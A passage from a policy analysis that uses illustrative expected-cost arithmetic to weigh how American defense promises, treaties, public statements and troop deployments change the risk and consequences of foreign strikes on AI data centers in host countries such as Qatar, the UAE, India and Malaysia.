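A host without an American promise can still retaliate by itself. India has nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and a record of acting alone. In May 2025, it struck targets in Pakistan two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. If an attacker thought India was 80 percent likely to respond and that its response would do 50 units of damage, India's own retaliation would add 40 units to the 15 expected from the United States, for a total of 55, compared with Qatar's 40. This objection is much weaker for Malaysia, which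 has no comparable forces.

The attacker may also need the host as a partner. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, and an unprovoked Chinese strike there would alarm the rest of Southeast Asia. It might also destroy computing that Chinese companies use. DayOne, which runs both of the Johor sites that Epoch AI names, began as the international arm of the Chinese company GDS. China would lose less computing of its own in a strike on the UAE, because the Emirati government agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips. But partnership does not reliably protect a host. Iran attacked the UAE in March 2026 despite extensive trade between the two countries.

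These two objections change the order of the hosts without treaties but give little reason to move any of them above Norway or Japan in peacetime.

The attacker may also want to show that an American promise is empty. Hosts with such a promise would then be more valuable targets, and the assumption of equal value would no longer hold. Suppose that destroying a data center is worth 20 units in any host, and that exposing a broken American promise is worth another 60. Where there is no promise to expose, the attacker's net gain is 20 − 15 = 5. In Qatar, the attacker sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will stay out, which adds 36 units of expected benefit. Its net gain there is 20 + 36 − 40 = 16, so Qatar is the better target even though striking it is riskier.

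In the same example, attacking a NATO host would bring a net loss of 32 units. But Russia might value discrediting NATO far more highly. If that were worth 200 units, the attack would bring a net gain of 10. A data center would suit this purpose, because a strike that killed nobody would give hesitant allies an excuse to do nothing. A promise of middling credibility could therefore attract attacks that would not happen if the promise were firm or absent. This is a serious objection to ranking hosts by escalation cost alone, though it applies only to an attacker willing to risk war with the United States.

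American ownership could also lead the United States to respond without a treaty. If it raised r_p by the same amount everywhere, every host would cost more to strike and the ranking would stay the same. It would probably matter most in hosts with no promise, where the United States has few other reasons to respond. Raising r_p there from 0.15 to 0.30 would double the cost of a strike to 30 units, still below Qatar's 40.

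There is little evidence that the United States would retaliate for a strike on an American-owned data center. It did not clearly retaliate for the strikes on Amazon in 2026, although it was already fighting Iran at the time. Ownership is also becoming harder to define. Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for 57 percent of the capacity of the world's largest cloud data centers, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets*, but the American company is a customer in several of the newest AI projects. An Emirati company is building Stargate UAE, and a company backed by Norway's Aker is building the Narvik site for OpenAI. An American president might find it harder to rally voters over an attack on a rented server hall, even if it ran American AI models.

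### What would make a host costlier to strike?

A ratified treaty would add the most to the cost of an open attack in peacetime. With the invented numbers, a treaty as credible as NATO's would raise the cost of such an attack on the UAE from 15 units to 70, but it would add only 2.5 units to the cost of a cyberattack. In a war like the one in 2026, a treaty with the United States alone would add nothing, because the NATO host's extra 30 units come from the other allies. Such a treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which no Gulf state has come close to winning.

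A public statement that named data centers would be much easier to make. A president could announce that the United States would treat a destructive attack on an American-operated data center in a particular host state like an attack on a port or power station, and could say which responses it would consider. This would settle whether "critical infrastructure" in the Qatar order includes data centers. The president could also say that the United States might respond to a cyberattack, the case general treaties leave most in doubt. If the statement raised r_p for a cyberattack on a host with no promise from 0.05 to 0.15, the escalation cost would rise from 2.5 units to 7.5, compared with 5 for the NATO host.

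That gain depends on the adversary believing the statement, and a later president could ignore it. An adversary could also take a list of protected sites as a sign that the United States cared less about the others. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered. The United States could reduce the risk of a similar misreading by describing a type of facility rather than listing buildings. A statement would also make an attack more valuable to an adversary that wanted to embarrass the United States.

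Stationing more American forces would probably help least. The UAE already hosts American troops, and in the 2026 war it faced more missiles and drones than any other Arab host. Interceptor crews are the most useful force for a data center, and they give an attacker less reason to fire at the area than a bomber base would. India and Malaysia avoid formal military alignment with the United States and would be unlikely to accept a permanent American base.

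For most hosts without a promise, a carefully worded statement looks like the most worthwhile option in peacetime. It would require little and could apply to the cyberattacks that a treaty hardly deters. In wartime, a host would gain more from air defenses and from promises by countries still outside the war.

### What a stronger promise could cost the United States

A treaty can make a strike less likely and still make a war involving the United States more likely. Suppose a host with no treaty has a 10 percent chance of being struck each year, and the United States would retaliate 15 percent of the time, so the yearly chance of American retaliation is 1.5 percent. A treaty might lower the chance of a strike to 4 percent but raise the chance that the United States would retaliate to 70 percent. The data center would be safer, but the yearly chance of American retaliation would rise to 2.8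 percent. To leave the United States at no greater risk, the treaty would have to lower the chance of a strike to about 2.1 percent.

The United States could reduce the risk of retaliation leading to a larger war by naming limited responses in advance, such as sanctions or a strike on the launch site. But the attacker might strike back even after a limited response, and a president who had promised to protect particular buildings would then find it harder to stop retaliating.

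A firm promise might also embolden the host. Saudi Arabia was again fighting the Houthis in 2026, and a broad treaty could have drawn the United States into that conflict. During the war with Iran, Gulf leaders talked Trump out of one major escalation, but Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran in July. A treaty could exclude attacks that the host had provoked, but deciding who provoked whom would take time, and an adversary could exploit the dispute.

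An American promise could also lead companies to take more risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. High premiums discourage companies from building where an attack is likely. If a promise lowered premiums, companies might put more chips in the Gulf, which would make its data centers more valuable targets and give the United States more to defend. The government could require companies that benefit from a promise to pay for interceptors, hardened buildings and spare capacity elsewhere.

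The United States could avoid most of these risks by encouraging companies to build in countries it has already promised to defend. The main drawback would be delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 34 months in Britain and 40 in South Korea, compared with 22 in the UAE before the war. In their model, a year's delay costs $550 million, or about 5.5 percent of an American data center's lifetime value.

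If the same percentage applied abroad, choosing Britain over the UAE would cost a company about as much as a 5.5 percent chance of losing the data center's entire value. Over the model's twelve-year lifetime, that is roughly 0.5 percent a year. The true break-even risk is somewhat higher, because a strike late in a data center's life destroys less value and some damage is repairable. Even so, a company that expected another war in the Gulf within a decade could reasonably accept a year's delay to build in Britain. It would be much less likely to accept a ten-year wait for power in central Tokyo.
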